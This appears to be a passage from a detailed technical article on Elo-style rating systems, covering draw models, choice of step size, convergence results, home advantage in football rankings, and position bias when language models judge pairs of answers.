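Szczecinski and Djebbi tested the updates on the Premier League seasons from 2009–10 to 2018–19, each with 20 teams and 380 matches. They gave all teams the same rating at the start of each season, used a K of 75 on FIFA's scale, and added a fixed home advantage. They scored forecasts only for the second half of each season, after the ratings had had time to spread out. They used probabilities derived from the bookmaker Bet365's odds as a benchmark.

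Averaging their ten season results, which they rounded to two decimals, gives these log-scores:

| Forecast | Average log-score |
|---|---|
| Bookmaker's odds | 0.948 |
| κ-Elo with κ = 0.7 | 0.973 |
| Plain Elo ratings, forecasts with κ = 1 | 0.982 |
| κ-Elo with κ = 1 | 0.983 |
| One third for every outcome | 1.099 |

Plain Elo did as well as κ-Elo with κ = 1 when both used κ = 1 to turn ratings into probabilities, even though plain Elo's update implies κ = 2. Using κ = 2 for the forecasts as well gave particularly poor results. So most of the benefit of a draw model came from the formula that turned ratings into probabilities. Szczecinski later developed this distinction between updating ratings and forecasting from them into a general method.

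Setting κ to 0.7 improved the average by another 0.01. The gain was largest in seasons with few draws. In 2013–14, for example, 17% of matches were drawn, and the log-score was 0.93 with κ = 0.7 and 0.96 with κ = 1. The comparison slightly favours 0.7, because Szczecinski and Djebbi chose this value from the average draw rate over the same ten seasons.

They nevertheless recommended κ = 1, because with a smaller κ a slightly stronger team can be more likely to lose than to draw, for example with probabilities of 0.42 for a win, 0.20 for a draw and 0.38 for a loss. They found this counterintuitive, though they admitted to having no clear answer. It isn't a good reason to reject the lower value. If only a quarter of matches between equal teams are drawn, each team loses 37.5% of them, and a slightly stronger team will lose only slightly less often. For matches between national teams, too, Szczecinski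 and Roatis found the best fit at κ = 0.8.

### When stronger players draw more

A single draw parameter implies that two beginners draw as often as two grandmasters with the same rating gap. Chess results contradict this. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games played from 1995 to 2007 between masters rated within 200 points of each other. At a given rating gap, draws became more common as the players' average rating rose, especially near the top. A plausible reason is that stronger players make fewer mistakes.

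Glickman's model multiplies Davidson's draw term by e^(β × m), where m is the average strength of the two players in natural units and β controls how fast draws increase with m. When β = 0, the model is the same as Davidson's. Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019 and estimated β at 0.120, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.138. Allowing draws to depend on strength lowered the deviance information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, from 44,553 to 43,821. Analysts commonly regard a drop of two or three as meaningful, but over so many games this drop amounts to an improvement in log-score of only about 0.015 per game.

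If we ignore the advantage of playing White, the fitted model gives a draw probability of 0.238 for two players rated 1500 and 0.284 for two players rated about 1850. (Glickman's paper prints 0.489 for the second pair because of an arithmetic error; its own formula gives 0.284.) If the ratings of the two players in the running example were exact, the favourite would win with probability 0.49, draw with probability 0.24 and lose with probability 0.27. Elo's half points imply 0.41, 0.46 and 0.13, respectively.

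The added realism makes the model less simple than Elo. Adding 100 points to everyone's rating now changes the draw probabilities, unless the draw parameter changes to compensate. A draw also becomes evidence that both players are strong. A gradient update with K = 20 would raise the combined rating of two 1500 players by about 1.8 points after a draw and lower it by about 0.6 after a decisive game, so players would no longer just exchange points. Glickman also concedes that draws may not increase with strength as simply as they do in the model.

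The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose players exchange moves remotely, has adopted a rating system based on Glickman's approach. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), nearly all games between its highly rated players now end in draws, and Glickman believes it is the first major organisation whose ratings let the chance of a draw depend on the players' strength. Under the ordinary update, a favourite with a 100-point lead who kept drawing would lose almost all of that lead, even if the favourite were the better player and a draw had been nearly certain from the start. The first draw would take away 2.8 points, and each later one somewhat less.

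### Ties in votes on AI answers

People who compare two AI systems' answers often can't choose between them. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, 20.4% of the 1,374,996 votes in a September 2024 dataset covering 129 chatbots were ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used this dataset in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* to compare ways of handling ties, fitting each method to all the votes at once.

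An earlier approach to ranking the chatbots added half of each pair's ties to each side's wins and then fitted the Bradley–Terry model. This is the batch version of Elo's half points. The fitted model's average negative log-likelihood was 0.6554, against 1.0095 for the Rao–Kupper model and 1.0100 for Davidson's. The first figure measures how well the model divides each vote between two sides, while the others measure how well the models predict which of three outcomes occurred. As Ameli and colleagues warn, the lower figure therefore does not show that half-wins fit better.

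The draw model implied by half points makes a comparison possible. Under that model, a win or a loss has twice the log-likelihood that it has in the half-win calculation. So does a tie, plus an extra ln 2. The average negative log-likelihood for three outcomes is therefore

2 × 0.6554 − 0.204 × ln 2 = 1.17.

This is about 0.16 per vote worse than either model with a tie parameter. It is even worse than the 1.10 from giving every outcome a probability of one third, mainly because the implied model gives a tie between equal chatbots a probability of one half. These figures all measure fit to the votes used for estimation, but the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models have only one more parameter than the half-win model, so overfitting can't explain a gap this large. Much of the gap would probably disappear if one kept the half-win ratings and added a suitable draw parameter for prediction, as in the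 Premier League test, but Ameli and colleagues didn't try this.

Ameli and colleagues also tried more flexible tie models, in which every pair of chatbots has its own tie parameter, built from contributions by the two chatbots. With ten contributions per chatbot, or 1,290 tie parameters in all, the Rao–Kupper figure fell only from 1.0095 to 1.0055. The typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair fell much more, from 67.4 to 32.1 on votes held out from the fitting. With twenty contributions per chatbot, it rose back to 66.4, a clear sign of overfitting. For individual pairs, the error fell by a factor of about six on the votes used for fitting and at best about two on the held-out votes, though Ameli and colleagues describe the improvement in fitting ties as two orders of magnitude.

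How ties were handled had less effect on the ranking. The leading chatbots' positions were stable across the 12 models that Ameli and colleagues compared. Lower-ranked chatbots moved more, but this depended more on whether a model allowed for correlations between chatbots' performances than on how it treated ties. Counting ties as half-wins is probably enough for identifying the top chatbots, but estimating the probability that users will prefer one chatbot to another requires a tie parameter.

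Ties also matter when developers use pairwise comparisons to train AI systems. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model to favour the better answer in each pair, using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the Bradley–Terry model with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which include ties explicitly. In experiments on translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to the training data made the standard method perform worse, but did not harm the modified versions.

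## Choosing the step size and the scale

The examples so far use the values of K and s from chess, but anyone who sets up ratings for another game has to choose both. The scale s is only a unit, like metres or feet, but K determines how quickly ratings respond to results and how much they fluctuate afterwards.

### Changing the unit

If an organiser multiplies s, K and every starting rating by the same factor, each D/s stays the same, and so do the expected scores. Every update is multiplied by that factor, so after any number of games each rating is that factor times what it would otherwise have been. Converting the running pair to FIFA's scale takes a factor of 1.5. The ratings become 2400 and 2250, and K becomes 30. The favourite's expected score is still 0.640, and a win earns it 10.8 points (1.5 × 7.2).

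Changing s alone changes the algorithm. If the organiser replaces the constant 400 with 600 but leaves K at 20 and the ratings at 1600 and 1500, the favourite's expected score drops from 0.640 to 0.595, and a win earns the favourite 8.1 points instead of 7.2. The ratings then have to spread until 150 points represent the difference in strength that 100 points used to, and they do so slowly because K/s, the step in natural units, is a third smaller. On the original scale, this is equivalent to cutting K to 13.3 and narrowing the gap between the two ratings to 67 points.

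### Speed against noise

A player who deserves a rating of 1600 but has one of 1500 will win half their games against opponents correctly rated at 1600, while the formula gives an expected score of 0.36 per game. With K = 20, the player's rating rises by an average of 20 × 0.14 = 2.8 points per game, or about 3% of the 100-point error.

The same reasoning works for any moderate error. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at its centre, so a rating that is e points too low produces a surplus of about e/(4s) per game and an average gain of K × e/(4s). The error shrinks by the fraction K/(4s) each time. This is exponential decay with a time constant of

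4s/K games,

after which about 37% of the original error remains. After two time constants 14% remains, and after three, 5%.

Luck works against this. The result of an even game, scored 0 or 1, has a variance of 1/4, so each game adds K²/4 to the variance of the rating. Meanwhile, the shrinking of errors removes a fraction K/(2s) of the variance already there (twice K/(4s), because variance is a squared quantity). The two effects balance when v × K/(2s) = K²/4, which gives a long-run variance of

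v = sK/2.

Zanco, Szczecinski and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic analysis of the Elo rating algorithm in round-robin tournaments*, derived these approximations for competitions in which everyone meets everyone else equally often, and Szczecinski later restated them in rating points. With s rounded to 174, they give the following figures:

| K | Standard deviation of a rating | Time constant | Two to three time constants |
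|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 points | 70 games | 139–209 games |
| 20 | 42 points | 35 games | 70–104 games |
| 40 | 59 points | 17 games | 35–52 games |
| 60 | 72 points | 12 games | 23–35 games |

Szczecinski's paper gives 35–50 games for K = 60, which doesn't follow from its formula. Tripling K makes the ratings adjust three times as fast and about 1.7 times as noisy. *Some comments on the Rating system*, in an older FIDE handbook, has a similar rule of thumb that a rating "turns over" in about 75 games when K is 10, 50 when K is 15 and 30 when K is 25. The formula gives 70, 46 and 28.

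Which K is better depends on how wrong the ratings are at the start and how many games will follow. For a player who starts 200 points away from the right rating, the two approximations together give these typical (root-mean-square) errors:

| Games played | K = 20 | K = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 153 points | 107 points |
| 30 | 93 points | 74 points |
| 100 | 43 points | 72 points |

The smaller step becomes the better choice after about 42 games.

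Zanco and colleagues argue that no number of games can guarantee that a particular player's rating has "converged", although rating organisers often say that ratings do so after some number of games. The average over many imagined repetitions of the same competition converges, while each actual rating keeps fluctuating. By convention, the starting rating has stopped mattering much after two to three time constants. The popular figure of 30 matches would then be right for a K between 46 and 70 on the chess scale. Szczecinski found that national football teams play so rarely that most of their ratings hadn't converged after six years of FIFA's ranking.

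Mismatches lengthen the time constant, because the curve is flatter when one side is a strong favourite and each result corrects less of the error. The long-run variance hardly changes, because predictable results also add less noise, which offsets the slower correction. In the analysis by Zanco and colleagues, the time constant grows by a factor of about √(1 + V/s²), where V is the variance of the players' true strengths. If strengths have a standard deviation of 123 points, the time constant rises from 35 games to 43.

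### Checking the formulas

That spread of strengths comes from a simulation Szczecinski used to test the variance formula. Thirty players met in random pairs, with results drawn from a Bradley–Terry model with a home advantage, and Szczecinski ran the competition 200 times. With K fixed at 60, the variance was 5,807 points squared, while the formula predicted 5,220. The corresponding standard deviations are 76 and 72 points. We should expect an error in this direction because the formula assumes small steps.

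In the other case, K varied at random between 10, 20 and 30. Szczecinski put the average of 20 into the formula, which predicted a variance of 1,740, and the simulation gave 1,762. The match is closer than it should be. The variance added by a game grows with K², so large steps raise the total more than small ones lower it, and the formula should use the average of K² divided by the average of K. This gives a variance of 2,030, or a standard deviation of 45 points instead of 42. The plain average is good enough here, but it would understate the noise more if a few important matches had much larger steps than the rest.

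Zanco and colleagues tested their analysis on ten seasons of the Italian men's volleyball league, from 2009–10 to 2018–19. Each season had 12 to 15 teams, which started with equal ratings and played 22 to 28 matches each. With a natural step of 0.1, equivalent to a K of about 17 on the chess scale, the ratings were still far from settled when the season ended. With a step of 0.87, or a K of about 150, they settled by the end of the season. With a step of 2.49, or a K of about 430, they were so noisy that they were hardly better than treating all the teams as equal.

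A K of 150 is far larger than the values used in chess, but it suited the volleyball teams because they differed enormously in strength and their ratings had only one season to reflect this. Zanco and colleagues found that the best step gets smaller as the number of games grows. They could calculate it for each season only because they had already estimated the spread of the teams' strengths from that season's results. An organiser choosing K before a season starts would have to estimate the spread from earlier seasons.

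Their upper limit on the step is easier to use. Rating everyone equally gives an error variance of V, so a constant K can improve on this in the long run only if sK/2 is less than V, or

K < 2V/s.

If the true strengths in a league have a standard deviation of 50 points, a K above 29 would eventually make the ratings less accurate than no ratings. A sensible K will usually be well below this limit.

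### When a gap means that one player is better

If two ratings have independent errors, each with variance sK/2, their difference has an error with variance sK and a standard deviation of √(Ks). Suppose that these errors follow a normal distribution and that nothing else is known about the players. The probability that the higher-rated player is really stronger is then

Φ(D/√(Ks)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 0.69 when D is half of √(Ks) and 0.84 when D is equal to √(Ks). Szczecinski therefore suggests calling one player better only if the gap is at least √(Ks). For s = 174, this is 59 points with K = 20 and 102 points with K = 60. (The paper prints 90 and 104, but the square roots of 3,480 and 10,440 are 59 and 102.) The running pair's 100 points give 95% confidence if K is 20 and just under 84% if K is 60. Anyone who wants 95% confidence with K = 60 needs a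 gap of 168 points.

Independence is the least troublesome assumption. It can't be strictly true, because the players' ratings come from the same games. If two players only ever play each other, their errors are exactly opposite, but the variance of the gap is still Ks because their individual ratings fluctuate less, by just enough to compensate.

Ignoring what else is known about the players matters more. A large rating gap is more likely to be luck in a pool of similar players than in a varied one. If the true strengths vary no more than the rating errors do, a gap of √(Ks) gives only 76% confidence, not 84%. The leader of a long list is especially likely to have been lucky, since luck helps players reach the top.

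The rule is hard to satisfy in top-level chess. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) set K permanently at 10 once a player's published rating has reached 2400, so the required gap is √1,740, or about 42 points. On the December 2026 list, Magnus Carlsen leads with 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are both 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). A 12-point lead makes it only 61% likely that Carlsen is stronger than Caruana, and the same holds for Nakamura. Carlsen lost almost 20 points in a single event in Budapest, which is more than his remaining lead.

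Further down the rankings, players many places apart can differ by only a few points. RIA Novosti's *Непомнящий поднялся с 22-го на 16-е место в рейтинге FIDE* (2026) lists Ian Nepomniachtchi in 16th place with a rating of 2725 and Dmitry Andreikin in 24th with 2714. An 11-point difference is too small to establish who is better. Carlsen's 79-point lead over Nepomniachtchi does pass the test, with 97% confidence.

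Szczecinski came to a similar conclusion from the March 2026 list, where neighbours in the top 20 were less than 20 points apart, but used 16 instead of 10 as FIDE's smallest K. The rule is somewhat too strict for chess, because it assumes that every game has a winner. A draw between equal players does not change their ratings, so if half the games are drawn, the variance halves and the required gap falls from 42 to about 30 points, which is still more than Carlsen's 12 points.

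According to ChessBase, Carlsen led the rating list by a considerable margin for many years. A long run of high ratings is much stronger evidence of a player's strength than one month's rating, but the older the ratings are, the less they show about who is stronger now.

### Steps that change over time

If strengths never changed, a constant K would waste information. The best possible estimate from n games against well-matched opponents of known strength has a variance of about 4s²/n, while the variance of a rating with constant K stops falling at sK/2. The two are equal at n = 8s/K, so with K = 20, a rating based on thousands of games is only as accurate as a good estimate from about 70. For the rating to keep improving, K would have to fall roughly as 4s/n, reaching 20 after 35 games and 10 after 70.

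But players do change. Suppose that a player's true strength shifts at random between games, typically by σ points. Each shift adds σ² to the error variance, and the balance between luck and correction becomes

v = sK/2 + 2sσ²/K.

The first term is noise, which grows with K, and the second is the error from lagging behind the player's real strength, which shrinks as K grows. Their sum is smallest when K = 2σ. A K of 10 suits players whose strength typically shifts by 5 points between games, which adds up to about 50 points over 100 games. When K = 2σ the two terms are equal, so the total variance is sK, twice what it would be if strengths were fixed. The gap needed for 84% confidence grows by a factor of √2, from 42 to 59 points for K = 10, before allowing for draws.

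A steadily improving player needs even larger steps. If a junior gains 2 points of true strength per game, their rating will lag that strength by about 70 points with K = 20 and 35 points with K = 40.

FIDE's regulations follow this logic roughly, with different steps for different players:

| Player | K |
|---|---|
| New to the list, until 30 games | 40 |
| Under 18 (to the end of the year of the 18th birthday) and rated below 2300 | 40 |
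| Others who have never reached 2400 | 20 |
| Anyone who has reached 2400 | 10 |

Thirty games at K = 40 are 1.7 time constants, which removes about 82% of a newcomer's starting error. But the step for established players depends on their level, not on how much is known about them. A grandmaster who returns after ten years away still has a K of 10 and may need well over a hundred games to reach the right rating. For rapid and blitz games, the notes to FIDE's rating calculator give a K of 20 for everyone.

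Unequal step sizes also mean that one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. If a newcomer rated 1500 with K = 40 beats an established player rated 1600 with K = 20, the newcomer gains 25.6 points and the opponent loses 12.8, so their combined rating rises by 12.8.

FIDE adds up all of a player's results in a month and uses the same starting rating for every game, so a very active player's rating could overshoot. To prevent this, FIDE lowers K whenever K times the number of games would exceed 700. A junior who plays 25 games in a month therefore gets a K of 28 instead of 40. FIDE gives no reason for the figure of 700, but it is close to 4s, which is about 695. When K times the number of games equals 4s, the month's games correct, on average, all of a moderate error in the rating. Above 4s, the rating would tend to overshoot.

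### Keeping an uncertainty for each player

A rating system can calculate K from how uncertain each rating is instead of fixing it by rule. Glicko, which Mark Glickman developed for chess, keeps a second number for each player to measure this uncertainty. Microsoft's TrueSkill, designed for online games, does something similar. Szczecinski and Tihon showed that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill are all special cases of a simplified Kalman filter. A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It keeps an estimate and the variance of the estimate's error, and gives a new measurement more weight when the estimate is uncertain.

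In the version with one variance per player, let v₁ and v₂ be the two players' error variances before the game and p the first player's expected score. For wins and losses under the logistic curve, the first player's rating changes by K₁ × (score − p), where

K₁ = s × v₁ / (s² + p(1 − p)(v₁ + v₂)).

Afterwards the variance falls, because the game has provided information:

new v₁ = v₁ × (1 − K₁ × p(1 − p)/s).

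The second player's formulas are the same, except that they start with v₂ instead of v₁. Before the next game, the method adds a little variance to allow for changes in strength.

Suppose the player rated 1500 is a newcomer with a standard deviation of 200 points, and the player rated 1600 is established, with a standard deviation of 40. The formula gives the newcomer a K of 175 and the established player a K of 7. If the newcomer wins, the newcomer gains 112 points and the established player loses between 4 and 5. The newcomer's standard deviation falls from 200 to 175, while the established player's barely changes. The established player therefore loses little from meeting a newcomer whose rating is inaccurate. With K = 20 for both players, Elo's update would instead move each rating by 12.8 points.

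When both variances are small compared with s², K₁ is approximately v₁/s. Elo's constant step therefore treats every player as equally uncertain at all times, with a variance of Ks. For K = 20 this is a standard deviation of 59 points, which is also the total error in the drift calculation above at the best K. If the added variance is zero, v₁ keeps falling and the step shrinks towards zero, as it should for fixed strengths. Szczecinski and Tihon prove that changing the unit is as harmless here as in Elo's update, provided the variances are multiplied by the square of the conversion factor.

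The benefit depends on choosing the added variance well. Szczecinski and Tihon tried a range of values on National Hockey League results. With the starting uncertainty they preferred, the best log-score was 1.0643. Allowing a tenth as much change in strength gave 1.0650, and five times as much gave 1.0698. Allowing too much change therefore did more harm than allowing too little, although the differences were slight. For the Premier League, they settled on no added variance.

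A variance per player is most useful when much more is known about some players than others, as happens when newcomers keep arriving or people return after long breaks. In a closed league where everyone plays equally often, the variances soon become similar, and a well-chosen common K works almost as well. A drawback of per-player variances is that players can no longer check a rating change from the two ratings alone.

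### What mathematicians have proved

The variance and time-constant formulas are approximations. The proofs about Elo's long-run behaviour are more certain but give fewer usable numbers.

*Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* proves that, for fixed strengths, random pairings and a constant K, the ratings converge exponentially fast to a stable long-run distribution, whatever their starting values. One step in the proof compares two rating lists for the same league, with different starting numbers but the same results. If a player's lead over an opponent is larger on one list, a game between them adds less to the lead on that list, or takes more away, so the lists move closer together. The paper proves that the distance between the lists shrinks to zero with probability 1. For the logistic curve, the condition is that K is less than 4s, or about 695 points in chess,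 which every practical system satisfies.

In the long-run distribution, any player can reach any rating, though extreme ratings are exponentially rare. For small K, the average error is at most a constant times √K, which agrees with the approximate standard deviation of √(sK/2). Halving the noise therefore requires dividing K by four, which quadruples the number of games needed to remove the starting errors.

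The small error in long-run average ratings, mentioned earlier, comes from the bend in the logistic curve. Among players with fixed strengths, a player's predicted score is exactly right when averaged over both opponents and time. But the curve flattens for a favourite, so an upward fluctuation in the rating gap raises the predicted score by less than an equal downward fluctuation lowers it. The average gap therefore has to be a little too large for the average prediction to be right. If the two players in the running example play only each other and their true gap is 100 points, their average rating gap with K = 20 will be about 103. This bias is tiny compared with the noise. Prediction still needs a scale correction, because the forecast from a particular rating gap can be wrong even when the average forecast is right.

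The accuracy of the ratings also depends on who plays whom. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti proved bounds on the bias and the variance that are proportional to the step size but become looser when the schedule connects the players poorly. For example, if the members of two clubs rarely meet, games within a club can't correct an error in the clubs' relative level, because they only move points between its members. If one game in 20 is against the other club and K is 20, the time constant for the gap between the clubs is about 350 games per player, ten times the figure for an individual in a well-mixed pool.

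## Allowing for home advantage, first move and answer position

Schedules can also distort ratings by giving some competitors more of their games under favourable conditions. A football team usually does better in its own stadium, and a chess player usually does better with White, which moves first. When a language model compares two answers, the answer in one position may have an advantage.

The usual remedy is to add a constant, the home advantage η, to the scaled rating difference:

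expected score of the home side = L(D/s + η) = L((D + ηs)/s),

where D is the home side's rating minus the visitor's. The visitor's expected score is 1 minus this, and on neutral ground η is left out. The second form amounts to lending the home side ηs points for one match. The rest of the update stays the same, so with equal K the two sides still exchange equal numbers of points.

The World Football Elo Ratings, an unofficial ranking of national teams, add 100 points to the home team's rating when calculating expected scores. In the running example, this makes the match even when the 1500 player is at home. When the 1600 player is at home, the effective gap is 200 points and that player's expected score is 0.760. With K = 20, the 1600 player gains 10 points for winning away but only 4.8 for winning at home.

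### Converting η between systems

In the conversions that Szczecinski describes, if only the unit changes, η stays fixed and the advantage in points, ηs, is proportional to s. If the expected-score curve changes but the ratings don't, ηs stays fixed and η changes.

The World Football Elo formula uses base 10 and the constant 400, so its 100-point home advantage gives an η of 100/400 = 0.25. In natural units, s is 173.7 and the same 100 points give an η of 0.576.

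| Version of the same advantage | s | η | ηs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10, as published | 400 | 0.25 | 100 points |
| Natural logistic curve | 173.7 | 0.58 | 100 points |
| Elo's Gaussian curve (approximate) | 283 | 0.35 | 100 points |
| Natural logistic curve, FIFA's unit | 260.6 | 0.58 | 150 points |

Both rules are easy to break by accident. Putting 0.25 into the natural formula gives the home team 43 points instead of 100. Copying the 100 points into FIFA's formula, which needs 150, gives only two thirds of the intended advantage.

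### Estimating the advantage

If home sides average 0.60 against equally strong visitors, η is the value for which L(η) = 0.60:

η = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405,

which is 70 points on the chess scale. In 380 games without draws, the number of matches in a Premier League season, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.10, or 18 points. One season is enough to show that home advantage exists but not to measure it precisely.

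The formula assumes equally strong sides and can underestimate home advantage when strengths differ. Suppose that η is 0.405, or about 70 points, but every match has a gap of 200 points, with the stronger side at home half the time. The home side then scores 0.826 on average when it is stronger and 0.322 when it is weaker, or 0.574 overall. Putting 0.574 into the formula gives only 52 points, because the logistic curve flattens when one side is a strong favourite. In Szczecinski's simulations, with a true η of 0.35, a formula based on average home scores also gave too low a value, 0.29, while fitting η together with the other prediction parameters gave 0.33 or 0.34.

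A worse error arises when strong teams play at home more often, as in play-offs that give the higher seed a home match. If the running pair has a true gap of 100 points and a true home advantage of 70, the favourite wins 72.7% of its home games and the weaker player wins 45.8% of theirs. If the favourite hosts 80% of the games, home sides win 67.3% overall, and the simple formula gives a home advantage of 126 points because it counts part of the favourite's strength as home advantage. Fitting the ratings with the advantage fixed at 126 points would then give a gap of about 72 points instead of 100.

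Fitting η jointly with the ratings avoids this error because it compares results between the same two players when they swap home and away. In natural units, the home side's log-odds are 0.981 when the stronger player hosts and −0.170 when the weaker player hosts. The average of these values is η, 0.405, and half their difference is the 100-point rating gap, 0.576. The solution for η and the gap is the same however often each player hosts.

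In the logistic-regression layout described earlier, η gets one extra column, with entries of 1 when the first player is at home, −1 when the second player is at home, and 0 on neutral ground. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to η is again the result minus the expected score, now summed over the home sides. This slope is zero at the best fit, so home sides score exactly as much in total as the model predicts. The method needs some variety in the schedule. If the favourite hosted every game, a home record of 72.7% could reflect a gap of 170 points with no home advantage, or a gap of 100 with an advantage of 70, and the results could not distinguish the two.

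### What happens without it

If the pair in the running example host each other equally often, leaving out η changes their ratings little. With a home advantage of 70 points, the favourite scores 0.727 at home and 0.542 away, an average of 0.635. Without η, that average implies a gap of 96 points instead of 100. Ratings will rise during a run of home games and fall during a run of away games, but with K = 20, even five straight home games against equals add less than 10 points on average.

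Forecasts of individual games worsen more. Someone who gives the favourite a 63.5% chance in every game will average a log-score of 0.656 in the long run, compared with 0.638 for someone who knows the two probabilities.

An unbalanced schedule also distorts the ratings. A player who has 80% of their games at home, all against correctly rated equals, will score

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56.

An update without η counts this as strength, so the rating settles where the expected score is 0.56, which is ln(0.56/0.44) × 173.7 = 42 points too high. More games don't reduce the error, because it comes from the formula rather than from luck.

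For a reasonably balanced competition, it is therefore possible to ignore home advantage in the update and add it only when making forecasts. Szczecinski tried this on simulated matches with draws, in which random pairings decided who played at home. With K = 20, forecasts without η had a log-score of 0.999, and adding η to the forecasts lowered it to 0.990. A method that used the correct η and draw model throughout reached 0.984. (Errors in the ratings slightly weaken the η that forecasts best.)

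### Home advantage in FIFA's ranking

FIFA's ranking of men's teams does not adjust for venue. Szczecinski and Roatis measured how much this worsens predictions, using 2,964 international matches from June 2018 to October 2021, 768 of them on neutral ground. In one test, they fitted all the matches at once and predicted each match from the others. In the other, they updated the ratings match by match and scored the forecasts for the second half of the period. Both tests weighted all matches equally and kept the draw probabilities implied by counting a draw as half a point.

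| Test | Log-score without η | Log-score with η |
|---|---|---|
| Batch fit | 0.948 | 0.918 |
| Match-by-match update | 0.917 | 0.892 |

They chose η to minimise the same log-scores, but fitting one extra parameter to so many matches can't improve the scores much through overfitting. In the match-by-match test, the share of results predicted correctly also rose, from 54% to 58%. Replacing the unrealistic draw probabilities brought a further gain about twice as large.

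Teams playing at home won 51% of matches, drew 22% and lost 27%. On neutral ground, the team listed as the home side won 39% and lost 37%, so being listed first made almost no difference. When the model includes draws, Szczecinski and Roatis estimate η as the logarithm of the ratio of home wins to away wins, log₁₀(0.51/0.27) = 0.28. This is close to the 0.3 they obtained by optimising the forecasts with a fitted draw parameter.

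With the draw probabilities implied by half points, the best value was 0.4. The higher value doesn't imply a larger home advantage, because changing the draw parameter also changes the expected-score curve. Both fits give a home team an expected score of 0.61 or 0.62 against an equal opponent. By the earlier calculation, a team that played 80% of its matches at home, and scored 0.62 at home and 0.38 away against equal opponents, would be rated about 76 points too high on FIFA's scale.

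In the published version of the study, which extends the data to 3,444 matches, Szczecinski and Roatis again recommend adding home advantage and call its absence surprising, since FIFA's women's ranking already includes it. FIFA could add it without changing the rest of its formula. Forecasters can also add it themselves. Szczecinski later kept FIFA's ratings and added the home advantage η only to the forecasts, which lowered the log-score for matches between November 2022 and July 2024 from 0.904 to 0.894.

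### The position of an answer

Researchers who rate AI systems often use another language model to judge which of two answers is better. The order of the answers then corresponds to the venue, and η is the advantage of appearing first, which can be negative.

Researchers test for an effect of answer position by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with four judges, each of which compared 1,200 pairs of summaries and had to choose a winner. The rate at which a judge picked the same position both times, and so changed its winner, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

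These flip rates don't measure η directly, because a judge that tossed a coin would flip on half the pairs without favouring either position. But random inconsistency alone can't produce a long-run flip rate above 50% when there are two possible verdicts, or above two thirds when ties are also possible. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 answer pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Random inconsistency could in principle explain all of Gemini's rate, but not all of Llama3's.

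*BayesJudge* (2026) used swapped pairs from SummEval, a collection of summaries of news articles, to estimate a separate position effect for each of three judges. All three leaned towards the second answer, whereas earlier studies had mostly found a preference for the first. Of 908 order-dependent verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, 794 favoured the second position, one favoured the first, and the rest followed neither pattern.

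If the estimated effects are read as values of η in natural units, they have the following consequences:

| Judge | η | Chance that the first of two equal answers wins | Apparent gap if the true gap is 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 47% | 100 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 36% | 93 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 9% | 33 points |

The last column assumes that each answer appears first equally often and that the rating formula has no η. Leaving out η shrinks rating gaps, as it did in the home-and-away example, where 100 points became 96, but a strong position effect makes the shrinkage severe. If every comparison uses the same judge, the ranking is unchanged, but forecasts from these ratings will be far too cautious.

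### Swap, randomise or fit

Randomising the order takes no extra work and prevents any system from being favoured on average. However, position still adds noise to each verdict, and randomising doesn't prevent the shrinkage.

Swapping the order and judging every pair twice cancels the effect within each pair. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this with the probabilities that a judge gives. If p is the probability given to answer A when it comes first, and q the probability given to answer B when B comes first, they use

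½ × (p + (1 − q))

as the corrected probability for A. With p = 0.80 and q = 0.60, A gets 0.60. Under a constant η, the value without position bias would be 0.62, the result of averaging the log-odds instead. Averaging probabilities therefore removes the preference for a position but still shrinks the gap a little. With yes-or-no verdicts, a flip simply becomes half a win for each answer, and the rating has to deal with an extra draw.

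The main drawback of swapping is that it doubles the number of judgements. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used a judge's internal activations from a single order to predict whether its verdict would flip when the order was swapped. The predictions beat a baseline without activations for all four judges tested. An evaluator with access to a judge's internals could therefore run the second judgement only for pairs that are likely to flip.

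Fitting an intercept means estimating η along with the ratings, as for home advantage. It needs only one judgement per pair and, if η is constant, also removes the shrinkage. With a strongly biased judge (η = −2.35) and nearly equal answers, swapping or fitting an intercept takes about three times as many judgements as an unbiased judge would need for the same accuracy, while randomising alone takes about ten times as many. These figures assume that repeated verdicts vary independently. With η = −0.11, all three methods are practically equivalent.

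One intercept can't represent judges with different position biases. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged half of a set of evenly matched pairs, a shared intercept would be about −0.95, which is 145 Elo points too strong for the first judge and 244 too weak for the second. A separate intercept for each judge solves this, but the position effect may also depend on the material. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, found that eight judges failed to reverse or preserve their verdicts correctly after a swap 28.9% of the time when the advertisements were labelled and 33.9% when they weren't.

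Flips should be concentrated among pairs close in quality even if η is constant, since a position effect worth 100 points can reverse the favourite only when the quality gap is below 100. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared a stronger and a weaker model from the same family ten times in each order, and the same model won overall every time. This result is compatible with no position effect or with one smaller than the quality gap, and the paper warns that near-ties could behave differently.

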